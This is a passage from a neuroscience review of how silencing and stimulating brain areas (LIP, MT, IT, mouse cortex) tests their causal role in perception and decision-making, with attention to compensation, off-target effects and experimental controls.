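The amount of tissue silenced is a more plausible explanation. Katz and colleagues injected 7.4 microlitres on average and estimated that this silenced a sphere with a radius of at least 2.5 mm. A sphere 5 mm across would miss part of a region 6 to 10 mm long, and neurons at the sphere's edge could take over quickly. In one session of the later study, a monkey that received only 8 microlitres showed no effect, which fits this explanation. But this was the monkey's fourth session, and its bias had already been shrinking. Katz and colleagues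 also found no relation between dose and effect among their own sessions.

The tasks also differed. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier study may have let the monkeys decide without adding up evidence over time, in which case there would be little reason to expect LIP to be involved. Katz and colleagues had also found no disruption with the classic moving dots, but they tested these in only two sessions.

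The monkeys in the later study could eventually do the task with much of LIP silent, so they did not need that tissue. But their initial bias suggests that LIP influences choices when it is working. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a null result does not rule out a causal role, or in their words, "causation does not imply necessity." The two-unit example shows this without any learning, since silencing one of two equally used units barely lowered accuracy.

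It is harder to establish that LIP's causal role is to accumulate evidence, because partial neglect could also explain the bias. Damage to one parietal lobe often makes people neglect the opposite side of space. A monkey with a milder form of this neglect would avoid the contralateral target regardless of how the dots moved, much as Katz and colleagues' monkeys did when they were free to choose either target. Jeurissen and colleagues accept that the bias is consistent with partial neglect, but argue that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents evidence for both answers, so silencing one side should mainly produce a bias even if LIP does accumulate evidence.

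Experiments with other tasks suggest that LIP has more than one function. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) notes that silencing LIP does not delay eye movements to remembered places, but does slow searches made without moving the eyes. This would fit a role in attention. But Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, favour a role mainly in choices made with the eyes, which is hard to reconcile with a general map of what deserves attention.

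It may also matter which part of the display falls in the silenced region. Katz and colleagues placed an answer target there instead of the moving stimulus, and said that researchers should also try the reverse. Freedman and colleagues had monkeys sort motion into arbitrary categories and respond with an arm movement. According to *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025), their inactivation experiments showed that LIP has a causal role in evaluating the stimulus itself. An animal might therefore rely on LIP much more to interpret what it sees than to choose between two eye movements.

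### When silencing one area disturbs another

A clear deficit can be as misleading as a null result. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions of the same areas. Suddenly silencing the motor cortex in rats severely disrupted a learned sequence of movements, and silencing a nucleus called Nif in songbirds severely degraded their learned courtship song. Yet both skills recovered spontaneously after permanent lesions. If the song depended on information in Nif, destroying Nif should have done at least as much lasting harm as silencing it.

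In the songbirds, the researchers found an explanation by recording from HVC, an area that receives input from Nif and controls song. Silencing Nif immediately disturbed activity in HVC. After a lesion of Nif, HVC activity and song both recovered within days. This would be expected if HVC neurons adjusted their own excitability to make up for the missing input.

A signal that carries no relevant information can still be temporarily necessary for a behaviour. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input exceeds 10 units. One source supplies 6 units at the right moment in a song and 2 at all other times. A second supplies a constant 5, which carries no information about when to fire. The total is 11 at the right moment and 7 otherwise, so the neuron fires only at the right moment. Suddenly removing the second source reduces the totals to 6 and 2, so the neuron stops firing and the behaviour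 is lost. If the neuron's threshold then falls to 5 over several days, it will again fire at the right moment.

Recovery after a lesion does not always mean that the original deficit was off-target. Monkeys with small MT lesions also recovered, and the simplest explanation is that intact motion-sensitive neurons took over. Recovery alone does not show whether another area learned to supply the missing information or merely returned to normal activity after the lesion disrupted it.

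The same ambiguity affects the LIP results. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere might upset the balance between the two sides of the brain, and the bias might fade as the balance returned. Two findings make this less likely. The monkeys still favoured fruit on one side after their decisions had nearly returned to normal, so the recovery was specific to the task. The bias also weakened across sessions at least three days apart, even though the muscimol had worn off between them. A general imbalance would probably have returned each session, whereas a learned way of doing the task could carry over. Jeurissen and colleagues do not know which neurons take over, and recording from other decision areas as the bias fades would be a more direct test.

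### The effects of training and timing

Training before an experiment can also change how much a task depends on an area. In the magnetic stimulation study described in the previous section, people no longer depended on MT for a motion judgement after training. *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training* (Liu and Pack, 2017) found that training could make monkeys more dependent on MT. When the monkeys had been trained on moving gratings, silencing MT with muscimol had little effect on their ability to judge the gratings' direction. After they were trained on random dots, silencing MT severely impaired their judgement of the gratings' direction.

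The gratings had not changed, and MT neurons respond well to moving gratings. Liu and Pack suggest that training had moved the readout of motion information between MT and earlier visual areas. Similarly, Katz and colleagues suggest that extensive training itself could have produced the LIP signals.

Other changes happen within a single trial. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small groups of MT neurons that preferred similar directions. The monkeys judged the direction of moving dots in a task that also measured their confidence. Suppression systematically changed their choices and confidence, but the effect weakened over tens of minutes and was largely absent when the stimulus and suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds.

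Fetsch and colleagues interpret this as compensation on two time scales, one of them too fast to detect by comparing blocks of trials. Muscimol in MT impaired Katz and colleagues' monkeys for whole sessions, but the light had affected only a small cluster of neurons, so many others with useful information about the same motion remained active. Researchers who silence a few neurons may therefore miss those neurons' contribution unless they measure behaviour almost immediately.

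Light works so quickly that researchers can also test when an animal needs an area. In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex*, Oude Lohuis, Pie and colleagues (2022) played mice a continuous tone while showing them moving stripes that occasionally changed orientation. Some mice earned rewards only for reporting changes in the stripes, while others had to report changes in the tone as well.

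Neurons in V1 responded first to the change in the stripes, with a second wave of activity on trials when the mouse reported the change. For changes that were hard to see, this later activity began to distinguish detected from missed changes after about 160 milliseconds in the vision-only group and 290 in the group that had to monitor both senses. The researchers started silencing V1 late enough to preserve the first response. Silencing impaired detection only if it began before the activity related to the report, so mice that monitored both senses needed V1 for longer, even though they saw the same stripes. From a single test of late silencing, a researcher could conclude that the later activity in V1 matters or that it doesn't, depending on the task.

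### Controls that separate the explanations

The simplest controls test whether the procedure itself changed the behaviour. Researchers inject saline instead of the drug, or perform the procedure without injecting anything. In optogenetic experiments, they can shine the light on animals that lack the light-sensitive protein. Electrodes at several distances from the injection show whether the neurons are silent and how far the silence extends. Varying the dose helps if a larger dose produces a larger effect, though the effect can level off once the whole relevant region is silent.

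A null result is more informative if the same injection changes some other behaviour, as it did when Katz and colleagues' monkeys were free to choose either target. Researchers can then look for compensation by analysing the first trials separately, alternating silenced and normal trials, and silencing the areas most likely to take over. Putting both targets on one side is a less direct way to test whether the other hemisphere is compensating. If silencing two areas together causes a deficit that silencing either one alone does not, each may have been compensating for the loss of the other.

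A positive result needs different checks. Moving the stimulus outside the affected part of the visual field should restore performance, as it did for MT. A control task of similar difficulty can reveal a loss of alertness or movement. Neither check rules out an off-target effect confined to the same task and the same part of the visual field, so researchers also have to record from connected areas or compare temporary silencing with a permanent lesion.

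Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, combined several of these controls. They proposed that the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals from LIP and helps move the eyes, ends a decision when the evidence for one target reaches a threshold. Silencing it on one side should raise the threshold for the target on the opposite side. Monkeys should then choose that target less often and more slowly, but they should become *more* sensitive to motion because they would gather more evidence before deciding. Ordinary damage to perception or movement should not improve sensitivity.

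Muscimol in the colliculus produced all three effects. Decisions in favour of the contralateral target took 180 milliseconds longer, but simple eye movements took only 50 milliseconds longer, so slower movement could not explain the whole delay. Sensitivity also rose somewhat during saline sessions, but it rose significantly more after muscimol. In a model fitted to the choices and response times, the threshold rose by 31.9 per cent after muscimol and 6.6 per cent after saline.

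In half of the muscimol sessions, the team also recorded from LIP. Firing there built up for longer and reached an average of 26.4 spikes per second before the decision ended, compared with 20.6 before the injection. A higher threshold further along the pathway would produce this change. But silencing the colliculus also weakened LIP's responses to the targets and slightly slowed its early build-up, and the model had to include a bias as well as the higher threshold. Some of the change in choices may therefore have come from disturbed activity in LIP or another connected area.

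## Stimulating neurons to change perception and choice

Silencing MT could impair motion judgements merely by removing a steady drive to another area. Stimulating MT neurons can test this. If the brain treats the firing of certain MT neurons as evidence of upward motion, making them fire more should lead the monkey to report upward motion more often. Stimulating neurons that prefer downward motion should do the opposite. If MT supplied only a steady, uninformative drive, it would not matter which of these neurons were stimulated. If stimulation only caused a general disturbance, it would add errors without shifting the monkey's answers in the predicted direction.

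When the prediction holds, changing this activity is sufficient to shift behaviour, even if the animal could do the task without these neurons. Stimulation can also reveal a contribution that silencing misses, as in the two-unit example, because it creates no loss for other areas to compensate for.

### Shifting judgements of motion

Salzman, Britten and Newsome published the classic experiment in 1990, and Newsome and colleagues describe it alongside the lesion work. MT suited the experiment because its neurons sit in columns that share a preferred direction. A weak current (10 microamperes, 200 pulses a second) directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip, roughly the scale of a column. At each site, the researchers showed dots moving in the neurons' preferred direction or the opposite one, in the part of the visual field that the neurons respond to. They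 applied the current on a random half of the trials. The monkeys earned a reward for reporting the true direction, so they gained nothing by letting the current influence their answers.

The researchers expressed the effect as the amount of visual motion that would have changed the choices equally. The monkey's choices follow the same kind of curve as in the LIP experiments, with a shift δ that the current produces:

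p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x + δ)))

Here p is the probability of choosing the preferred direction and x is the *motion coherence*, the percentage of dots that move together, which is negative when they move in the opposite direction. In one experiment the current affected choices as much as adding 7.7 per cent coherence in the preferred direction, and in another as much as adding 20.1 per cent. An unbiased monkey that needs 10 per cent coherence to be right 82 per cent of the time would choose the preferred direction half the time when the dots have no net direction. The smaller effect would raise that to 76 per cent and the larger one to 95 per cent.

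Stimulation significantly biased choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those the bias was towards the neurons' preferred direction. The researchers also stimulated two sites only 250 micrometres apart, on either side of a point where the preferred direction reversed, and biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions, which a steady drive from MT cannot explain. Some of the sites with no significant effect may have been poor targets, because the researchers could check the neurons' preferences only along the path of the electrode.

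The monkeys answered with an eye movement, and two facts count against the possibility that the current triggered this movement without changing the evidence. The positions of the answer targets varied from site to site and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The effect also shrank greatly or vanished when the dots appeared outside the neurons' part of the visual field, but the dots' location should not matter if the current directly caused an eye movement.

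The experiment shows that a direction signal starting in MT can drive the judgement, but it leaves open which neurons carried the signal onwards and how much of the brain it passed through. Activity may have spread from the stimulated column to others, and if columns with similar preferences connect to one another in MT as they do in V1, the spread would have recruited more neurons with the same preference.

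### Faces in monkeys

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, applied the method to IT, where face-selective neurons form relatively large clusters. Two monkeys saw a face or some other object for 54 milliseconds, partly hidden by visual noise, and looked at one of two targets to report which it was. The researchers measured each site's preference for faces as

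d′ = (M_f − M_n) / √((σ_f² + σ_n²)/2)

where M_f and M_n are the average responses to faces and to other objects, and σ_f² and σ_n² are the variances of those responses. They called a site face-selective if d′ was above 1.

The current significantly shifted choices towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites. It did so at only one of the 55 other sites, and that site's d′ of 0.94 was just below the cut-off. No site showed a significant shift the other way. Stimulating larger clusters of face-selective neurons produced larger effects.

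The effect of stimulation also depended on its timing. When pulses came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, as IT begins to respond, their effects had a correlation of 0.64 with the site's selectivity. For pulses in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach IT, the correlation was not significant. The later pulses also reduced the juice the monkeys earned, and reduced it more when they shifted choices further, so the monkeys were not simply learning to respond to the current in a way that earned more juice.

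Because the monkeys had only two possible answers, their choices don't show what they saw. The noise might have looked like a face, or the monkeys might have become readier to answer "face". In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) tested appearance more directly by having monkeys judge whether two pictures were the same. A current that changes how one picture looks should make identical pictures seem different. Stimulating a face patch strongly distorted the perception of faces, but only when the electrode was near the centre of the patch. It did not affect the perception of many other objects, but it did affect the perception of apples, which are round like a face, and of cartoon houses.

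The result shows that later areas respond to activity in a face patch even when the monkey is looking at an apple. It does not show that the patch contributes to seeing an apple without stimulation, because the current drives neurons that an apple may hardly excite. *It is not just the category* reports a similar complication for a body patch, a region of IT that responds to bodies. The behavioural effects of current there depended on several interacting factors, not simply on the category the neurons preferred.

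### What patients report

People can describe what stimulation does to their perception. In 2012 a team at Stanford reported on a 45-year-old man who had electrodes on the surface of his brain to locate the source of his epileptic seizures. Two of the electrodes, a centimetre apart, lay over face-selective regions of the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. fMRI and recordings from the electrodes had both identified these regions. When the team passed a current of a few milliamperes between the two electrodes, the man told the person he was looking at, "You just turned into somebody else. Your face metamorphosed." He later explained that the features had become distorted rather than turning into another person's intact face.

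He described such distortions in seven trials with current, but not in four sham trials or in three trials with nearby electrodes. A television and the words on a balloon looked only slightly different to him, though the team tested each just once. The current did not noticeably affect his ability to name famous people in photographs. He made one error in five with current and two in five without.

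This effect is closer to disruption than the one in MT. The current distorted a face the patient was already seeing, and the team estimated that each electrode covered about 500,000 neurons, far too many to activate selectively. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* extends the work to 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 of them face-selective. Stimulating some of the face-selective sites made patients report distorted faces, but only with real current. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because clinical conditions did not allow the controls usual in animal experiments.

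The distortion may arise away from the electrode. In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, researchers stimulated four face-selective regions in one patient while recording from other regions. Stimulating any of the four weakened face-selective activity in distant regions, including some in the opposite hemisphere. If such distant effects were confined to the face network, they would look just as specific to faces as a local effect.

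Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) used stimulation to test whether perception depends on the information about other objects that pattern analysis can extract from face-selective regions. When they stimulated such a region, their patient saw an illusory face on whatever object he was looking at, but the object itself looked the same. They took this as a warning against assuming that the brain uses everything researchers can decode. However, a current that drives the whole region does not reproduce the slight differences between its patterns for a shoe and a bottle, so the test could miss a role for those differences in perception.

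### Choosing individual cells

An electrode activates the neurons near its tip, so these experiments depended on similar neurons being close together. In mouse V1, neurons that prefer different orientations are mixed together, so an electrode can't activate only those that prefer vertical stripes. *Patterned optogenetic stimulation* can target individual neurons. Researchers give neurons a light-sensitive protein and a fluorescent indicator that brightens when the cells fire. After recording which cells respond to which stimulus, they use a hologram to split a laser beam into many small spots, each aimed at a chosen cell.

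In *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), Marshel, Kim and colleagues trained mice to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes by licking for one and not for the other. They then stimulated cells that preferred one of the two orientations. Stimulating about 20 cells was enough to produce the response the mice had learned for that orientation, and smaller groups in a deeper layer of the cortex worked as well as larger groups nearer the surface. Once the researchers stimulated a critical number of cells, many others with similar preferences began to fire, and the resulting activity resembled the response to real stripes.

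Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling visually guided behavior by holographic recalling of cortical ensembles*, used a similar licking task and stimulated even fewer cells. They looked for groups of V1 cells that tended to fire together in response to the rewarded stripes, and for members of each group that could set off the rest. Stimulating two of these members improved the mice's performance. When no stripes were on the screen, stimulating them could make the mice lick as if the rewarded stripes had appeared. Activating cells with no preference for the stripes made performance worse.

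The researchers chose the two cells because stimulating them recruited a larger group, whose activity accompanied the behaviour. The number of cells stimulated is therefore a minimum for starting the process, and is weak evidence of how many cells a mouse uses to see stripes.

In *Targeted activation of hippocampal place cells drives memory-guided spatial behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested memory for places in mice. A *place cell* is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is in a particular location. The mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked at a remembered spot to get a reward. Stimulating a small number of place cells that fire at that spot made the mice lick as though they had arrived, while stimulating cells that fire at the start of the corridor made them more likely to run past the reward. Recordings had long shown that place cells carry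 information about location, and this experiment is direct evidence that their activity can guide behavior.

Animals can also learn to respond to stimulation that has no natural meaning to them. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation in visual cortex, reports that monkeys can detect current in areas beyond the early visual cortex, but apparently only after extensive training. A mouse that licks when a laser switches on might have learned that the odd sensation predicts water. Researchers can check for this by also stimulating an equal number of cells with other preferences. If the animal merely detects that something has happened, stimulating either group should produce the same response.

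### Patterns the brain never produces

The main objection to stimulation is that it can create activity that never occurs naturally. A train of current pulses makes many neighbouring neurons fire together, regardless of how they would have responded to a picture. If the animal's behaviour then changes, the cause may be a pattern of activity that plays no part in normal perception.

Human reports partly support the objection. Stimulating V1 with current reliably makes people see phosphenes at the position the retinotopic map predicts. One patient described them as "like a star in the sky". Cicmil and Krug report that it is harder to evoke any sensation in later visual areas. They suggest that these areas may work with more complex patterns, which current at a single point cannot easily produce. Still, in some cases the sensation closely matches what the site responds to. One patient saw a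 "blue, purple colour" during stimulation at a site that turned out to respond most strongly to that colour.

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) describe the problem geometrically in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*. A population of neurons normally produces only some of the activity patterns it could in principle produce, because the neurons' connections and shared inputs make them vary together. These patterns occupy a limited region of the space of possible patterns. A perturbation may move activity to another point in that region, which the brain might have reached by itself, or to a point outside it.

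In the two-unit example, trials cluster along the diagonal of a plot of r₁ against r₂. If the experimenter raises both units' activity by 2 on a trial where s is −1, activity stays near the diagonal and is exactly what a stimulus of +1 would have evoked. Raising r₁ alone by 2 moves activity away from the diagonal. Without stimulation, r₁ exceeds r₂ by 2 or more on only about one trial in 1,300.

That is harmless if the subject adds the two responses. But suppose a third cell fires only when r₁ exceeds r₂ by more than 2, and its firing makes the subject report +1. The cell would almost never fire naturally, but raising r₁ by 2 would make it fire on half the trials. The subject's choices would then shift through a route that normally has almost no influence. Conversely, if later neurons ignore r₁ and r₂ whenever the two differ this much, raising r₁ would not change the subject's choices, even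 though the subject normally relies on r₁.

The objection weakens some conclusions more than others. In MT, the effects agreed with the neurons' preferences at 29 of 30 sites, which would be very unlikely if the rest of the brain could not read the artificial activity. This is good evidence that direction signals in MT inform the judgement. It is much weaker evidence about the form those signals take, such as whether later neurons respond to the number of spikes or to their timing. A null result is the weakest evidence of all, because the rest of the brain may have been unable to read the stimulated pattern. The patterned experiments in mice partly answer the objection by showing that activity spread through the recorded cells in a natural-looking way, but it may not have done so in the rest of the brain.

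### Changing the picture instead of the tissue

Another way to control neurons is through the eyes. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, shifted activity in monkey IT in a chosen direction by subtly altering photographs. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 images, typically at ten sites in IT. Overnight they fitted an artificial network to these responses and searched for pixel changes to new photographs that would have the desired effect in the network. The next day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs.

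Suppose the aim is to raise activity at one site and leave the others alone. The target direction û is then a vector with 1 for that site and 0 for the rest. If an altered photograph changes the population's response by Δ, the intended effect and the side effect are

intended effect = Δ · û

side effect = |Δ − (Δ · û)û| / √(n − 1)

where n is the number of sites. With three sites and a change of (3, 1, −1), for instance, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is 1. Gaziv and colleagues measured these quantities in standard deviations of the responses to ordinary photographs, after correcting for correlations between sites.

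Across four experiments with more complex targets, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations. This was about 2.5 times the side effect for single photographs. Averaging over photographs raised the ratio to nearly five, because the side effects pointed in different directions and partly cancelled. The network had predicted even better control. It also predicted that no single alteration would work for every photograph, so each photograph needed its own.

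The altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers, yet some of them drove IT far above its usual activity. One site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to the original photographs and averaged 514 in response to the altered ones. Activity evoked through normal vision can therefore still fall outside the natural range.

The experiment measured neural activity but not behaviour. If monkeys could not tell the altered photographs from the originals, large changes at these sites would have little effect on perception, and Gaziv and colleagues raise the possibility that many IT patterns correspond to one percept. If behaviour did change, the cause would still be uncertain, because the altered pixels first affect the retina and every visual area on the way to IT, and the researchers monitored about ten sites in an area with some 10 million neurons. The method controls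 the recorded sites more finely than an electrode does, but it changes the stimulus, which other perturbation experiments take care to hold constant.

### The same kind of current in two areas

If the effect of a perturbation depends on how neurons arrange their information, researchers should be able to predict that effect from recordings. *Linking neural population formatting to function* (Ruff, Markman and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in MT and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area linked to decisions and expected reward. Two monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction of motion by looking at a point on a surrounding ring. They earned more juice for accurate answers, but coloured sections of the ring raised or lowered the reward, so it made sense to favour the directions that earned more juice.

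Both areas carried information about motion and reward, so decoding alone would have suggested that they had similar roles, but the information was arranged differently in each. In MT, motion and reward changed the activity pattern along largely separate dimensions, so a readout could extract either without interference from the other. In prefrontal cortex, the dimensions overlapped, so the same pattern could indicate different directions of motion under different reward conditions.

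Ruff and colleagues then built an artificial network with two modules, one for each arrangement, and stimulated its units. In the MT-like module, stimulation usually produced a compromise between the motion on the screen and the preferred direction of the stimulated unit. If these were 100 degrees apart and equally influential, the answer would fall about 50 degrees from each. In the prefrontal-like module, the network's answer was one direction or the other and essentially never anything in between.

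| | MT | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and reward information | Largely separate dimensions | Overlapping dimensions |
| Network's prediction | Answers in between | One direction or the other |
| Sites stimulated in monkeys | 50 | 33 |
| Effect on monkeys' choices | Answers in between | One direction or the other |
| Influence of reward on the effect | Little | Strong |

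The monkeys behaved as the network predicted. The current might simply have been more powerful in one area, so the researchers weakened the visual motion to increase the current's relative influence. The effects grew in both areas, but they still did not resemble each other. In prefrontal cortex, the current had much more effect when the stimulated neurons' preferred direction was also the one with the larger reward.

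The contrast is partly due to the task. Earlier experiments with MT stimulation had found all-or-none choices when the two directions were far apart, and Ruff and colleagues occasionally saw the same when they removed the differences in reward.

They describe their result as a causal link between the arrangement of information and its function. But the experiment manipulated activity, not the arrangement, and the two areas differ in other ways that could explain the results. Prefrontal cortex also helps to plan eye movements, which the monkeys used to answer. Stimulating it might have evoked a competing plan to look at one part of the ring, and an animal can carry out only one such plan at a time. The same ambiguity applies to the network, because its prefrontal-like module is closer to the output and the network always chooses the direction with the highest predicted reward. A stronger test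 would be to change the arrangement within a single area, perhaps by training the monkeys on a different task, and measure whether the effect of the same current changed too.

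## Decoding and perturbation compared in the same system

Ruff and colleagues compared what they could decode with the effects of stimulation in two areas of the monkey brain. In mice, researchers can make a similar comparison at dozens of sites, because much of the cortex lies just under the skull and light passes through the bone. They map where they can decode each part of a task, then silence the same sites one at a time.

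### Two maps of the mouse cortex

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, trained mice to compare gratings on screens to their left and right. The mice earned water by turning a wheel to bring the higher-contrast grating to the centre, or by holding the wheel still if both screens were blank. A mouse could fail to respond to a grating (a miss) or turn the wheel the wrong way, so the researchers could separate the decision to move from the choice of direction.

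They first imaged the upper surface of the cortex in mice whose neurons carried a fluorescent indicator of activity. Activity began in V1 about 47 milliseconds after the gratings appeared and reached the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area, at about 98 milliseconds. If the mouse was going to move, activity then spread over most of the imaged surface in both hemispheres before the wheel turned at about 229 milliseconds.

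The researchers tested three kinds of decoding at each site, always comparing trials that matched in other respects. They could decode the presence of a grating from visual and frontal cortex. Shortly before the movement, they could decode whether the mouse would move from most of the imaged cortex. They could not decode which way it would turn from any site. Electrode recordings from the same task gave a similar picture, with a few neurons that predicted the direction:

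| Area | Neurons that signal a grating on the opposite side | Neurons that predict movement | Neurons that predict its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 25.2% | 2.8% | Not above chance |
| Secondary motor cortex | 5.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Primary motor cortex | None reported | 15.3% | 1.8% |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | None reported | 20.1% | 3.0% |

In other mice, the researchers silenced 52 sites with a laser that made inhibitory neurons fire. On trials with equal gratings on both sides, silencing the visual cortex in one hemisphere shifted choices away from the opposite grating by 35 per cent. Silencing the secondary motor cortex shifted them by 22 per cent, and silencing other regions had no reliable effect. Across sites, the shift was proportional to how accurately the researchers could decode the opposite grating there.

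The movement signals had no such relation to the effects of silencing. Silencing the primary motor cortex did not make the mice miss more often, even when the researchers nearly tripled the laser power. It only reduced the wheel's peak speed, by 21 per cent.

Brief laser pulses to the visual cortex stopped affecting performance about 130 milliseconds after the gratings appeared, and pulses to the secondary motor cortex stopped affecting it after about 174 milliseconds. These times also matched the peaks of stimulus decoding in the two areas.

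The two maps therefore match for the stimulus but not for the movement. The widespread movement signals may be copies of a command from elsewhere, or may control details of posture that the researchers did not measure. Zatka-Haas and colleagues also accept that, because they silenced one site at a time, other areas could have compensated and hidden a site's contribution. The proportional relation for the stimulus is less precise than the number of sites suggests, because the light spreads about a millimetre and neighbouring sites are not independent tests.

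### Predicting the effect of silencing from recordings

Zatka-Haas and colleagues went beyond comparing maps by using the imaging data to predict what silencing would do. They assumed that a circuit further along the pathway adds up visual activity V and frontal activity M from the left (L) and right (R) hemispheres. The evidence for a left turn is

Z_L = α_L + v_c V_R + v_i V_L + m_c M_R + m_i M_L

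and the evidence for a right turn, Z_R, has the same form with the hemispheres swapped. The weights v_c and m_c apply to activity in the hemisphere opposite the turn, v_i and m_i to activity in the hemisphere on the same side, and α_L is a constant. The probability of a left turn divided by the probability of no turn is e^(Z_L), and likewise for a right turn.

The fitted weights differed between the areas. Activity in the right visual cortex favoured left turns and counted against right ones, so v_i was negative. Activity in the frontal cortex of either hemisphere favoured turns in both directions, but favoured turns towards the opposite side more strongly.

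This difference leads to different predicted errors. Suppose a grating on the left gives Z_L = 2 and Z_R = −1, so the mouse turns correctly on 84 per cent of trials and wrongly on 4 per cent. If silencing the right visual cortex lowers Z_L by 2 and raises Z_R by 1, correct turns, wrong turns and misses become equally likely. If silencing the right frontal area lowers Z_L by 2 and Z_R by 1, correct turns and misses each occur on 47 per cent of trials, and wrong turns on 6 per cent.

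With its weights fitted to the imaging data, the model predicted that silencing either area would increase misses, but that only silencing the visual cortex would increase wrong turns. A further silencing experiment gave results close to these predictions. That is stronger evidence than two similar maps, because the researchers had fitted the weights without any silencing data. The results don't show where the brain combines the signals, but Zatka-Haas and colleagues suspect it happens in structures below the cortex.

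### A map of the whole brain without interventions

The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of 12 laboratories, has recorded from many of those structures. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from 139 mice that turned a wheel to centre a single grating. Electrodes in 279 brain areas detected 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons. The main analyses covered 201 areas.

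Some variables were decodable from far more areas than others. Whether the mouse had been rewarded was decodable from nearly every area in the 200 milliseconds after feedback, although much of this signal probably came from licking up the water. Wheel speed was decodable from 163 of the 201 areas. The mouse's upcoming choice was decodable from many areas, most strongly in the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus, hypothalamus and cerebellum. The side on which the grating appeared was decodable from fewer areas.

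The decoders did not separate correlated variables, such as the side of the grating and the choice. In a stricter test comparing trials that differed in only one variable, the firing of 4 per cent of neurons varied with the choice and that of 0.5 per cent with the side of the grating.

We can infer little about a signal's importance from how common it is. Visual signals are relatively rare in this map, yet Zatka-Haas and colleagues got their largest effects by silencing visual cortex in a similar task. Meshulam and colleagues say they cannot determine from their data whether different brain systems make specific contributions to the decision. But they also conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour, and recordings cannot support that conclusion. In the earlier study, the primary motor cortex also carried strong signals, yet the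 mice chose normally when it was silenced.

The map is more useful as a guide to where researchers should intervene next. One candidate is the gigantocellular reticular nucleus, a hindbrain region that had the strongest choice signal by one measure. But the hindbrain also helps produce movement, so silencing this region might stop a mouse from turning the wheel without affecting its decision.

### Causal maps change with the task and the strategy

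A silencing map describes the brain during one task. In *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions*, Coen, Sit and colleagues (2023) again silenced 52 sites, but in mice that located sounds as well as gratings. Silencing the visual cortex impaired choices based on gratings but not those based on sounds. Silencing the secondary motor cortex impaired both about equally. Consistent with this, recordings showed that activity in the front part of this area reflected the sum of the visual and auditory signals.

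The number of areas an animal needs can also change with the task. Pinto, Rajan and colleagues (2019), in *Task-dependent changes in the large-scale dynamics and necessity of cortical regions*, trained mice to choose a side in a virtual maze. There were only a few areas where silencing impaired performance when a visible target guided the mice, but such areas covered much of the upper cortex when the mice had to add up evidence or remember it.

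An animal may also rely on the same area differently from one trial to the next. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, analysed imaging and silencing data from 54 mice that had to add up evidence. In their statistical model, a mouse switches between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for turning the stimulus and any side preference into a choice. They estimated the state on each trial from the sequence of choices. They found an engaged state, in which the mice followed the stimulus, and two disengaged states, in which they strongly favoured the left or the right.

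Silencing tended to increase the side preference in the engaged state and to reduce it in the two disengaged states. Averaging over states could cancel these opposite effects. In the engaged state, silencing frontal areas had the clearest effects, and frontal activity carried more information about the choice than in the disengaged states, so the decoding results and the silencing effects changed together.

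*Elucidating the state-dependence of cortical involvement in decision-making* (Mohammadi, 2025) describes an earlier analysis of 20 mice. In the disengaged states, silencing frontal areas nearly eliminated the side preference and made mice more likely to switch into the engaged state. That analysis found four main states instead of three, so the division into strategies depends partly on the data and the model. Because researchers randomise the laser but not the mouse's strategy, something that accompanies disengagement, such as tiredness or lack of thirst, could be changing the effect of silencing.

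### When silencing shifts the balance between hemispheres

Silencing an area in one hemisphere can change choices even if losing its information matters little. In *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained mice to report whether a single whisker on the right had moved by licking a spout on the right for "yes" or one on the left for "no". They fitted the same kind of curve as in the LIP experiments, but wrote the exponent β(x − α) as β₀ + β₁x, where x is the size of the whisker movement, β₀ is the bias towards "yes" and β₁ is the sensitivity to the whisker.

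Whisker signals cross to the opposite side of the brain, so the left primary somatosensory cortex (S1) receives most of the information about a right whisker. Silencing the left S1 lowered β₀ by a median of 1.14 and had no reliable effect on β₁. With a drop of that size, a mouse that normally said "yes" to a particular movement on 50 per cent of trials would do so on 24 per cent, and a mouse that said "yes" on 20 per cent of trials without movement would do so on 7 per cent.

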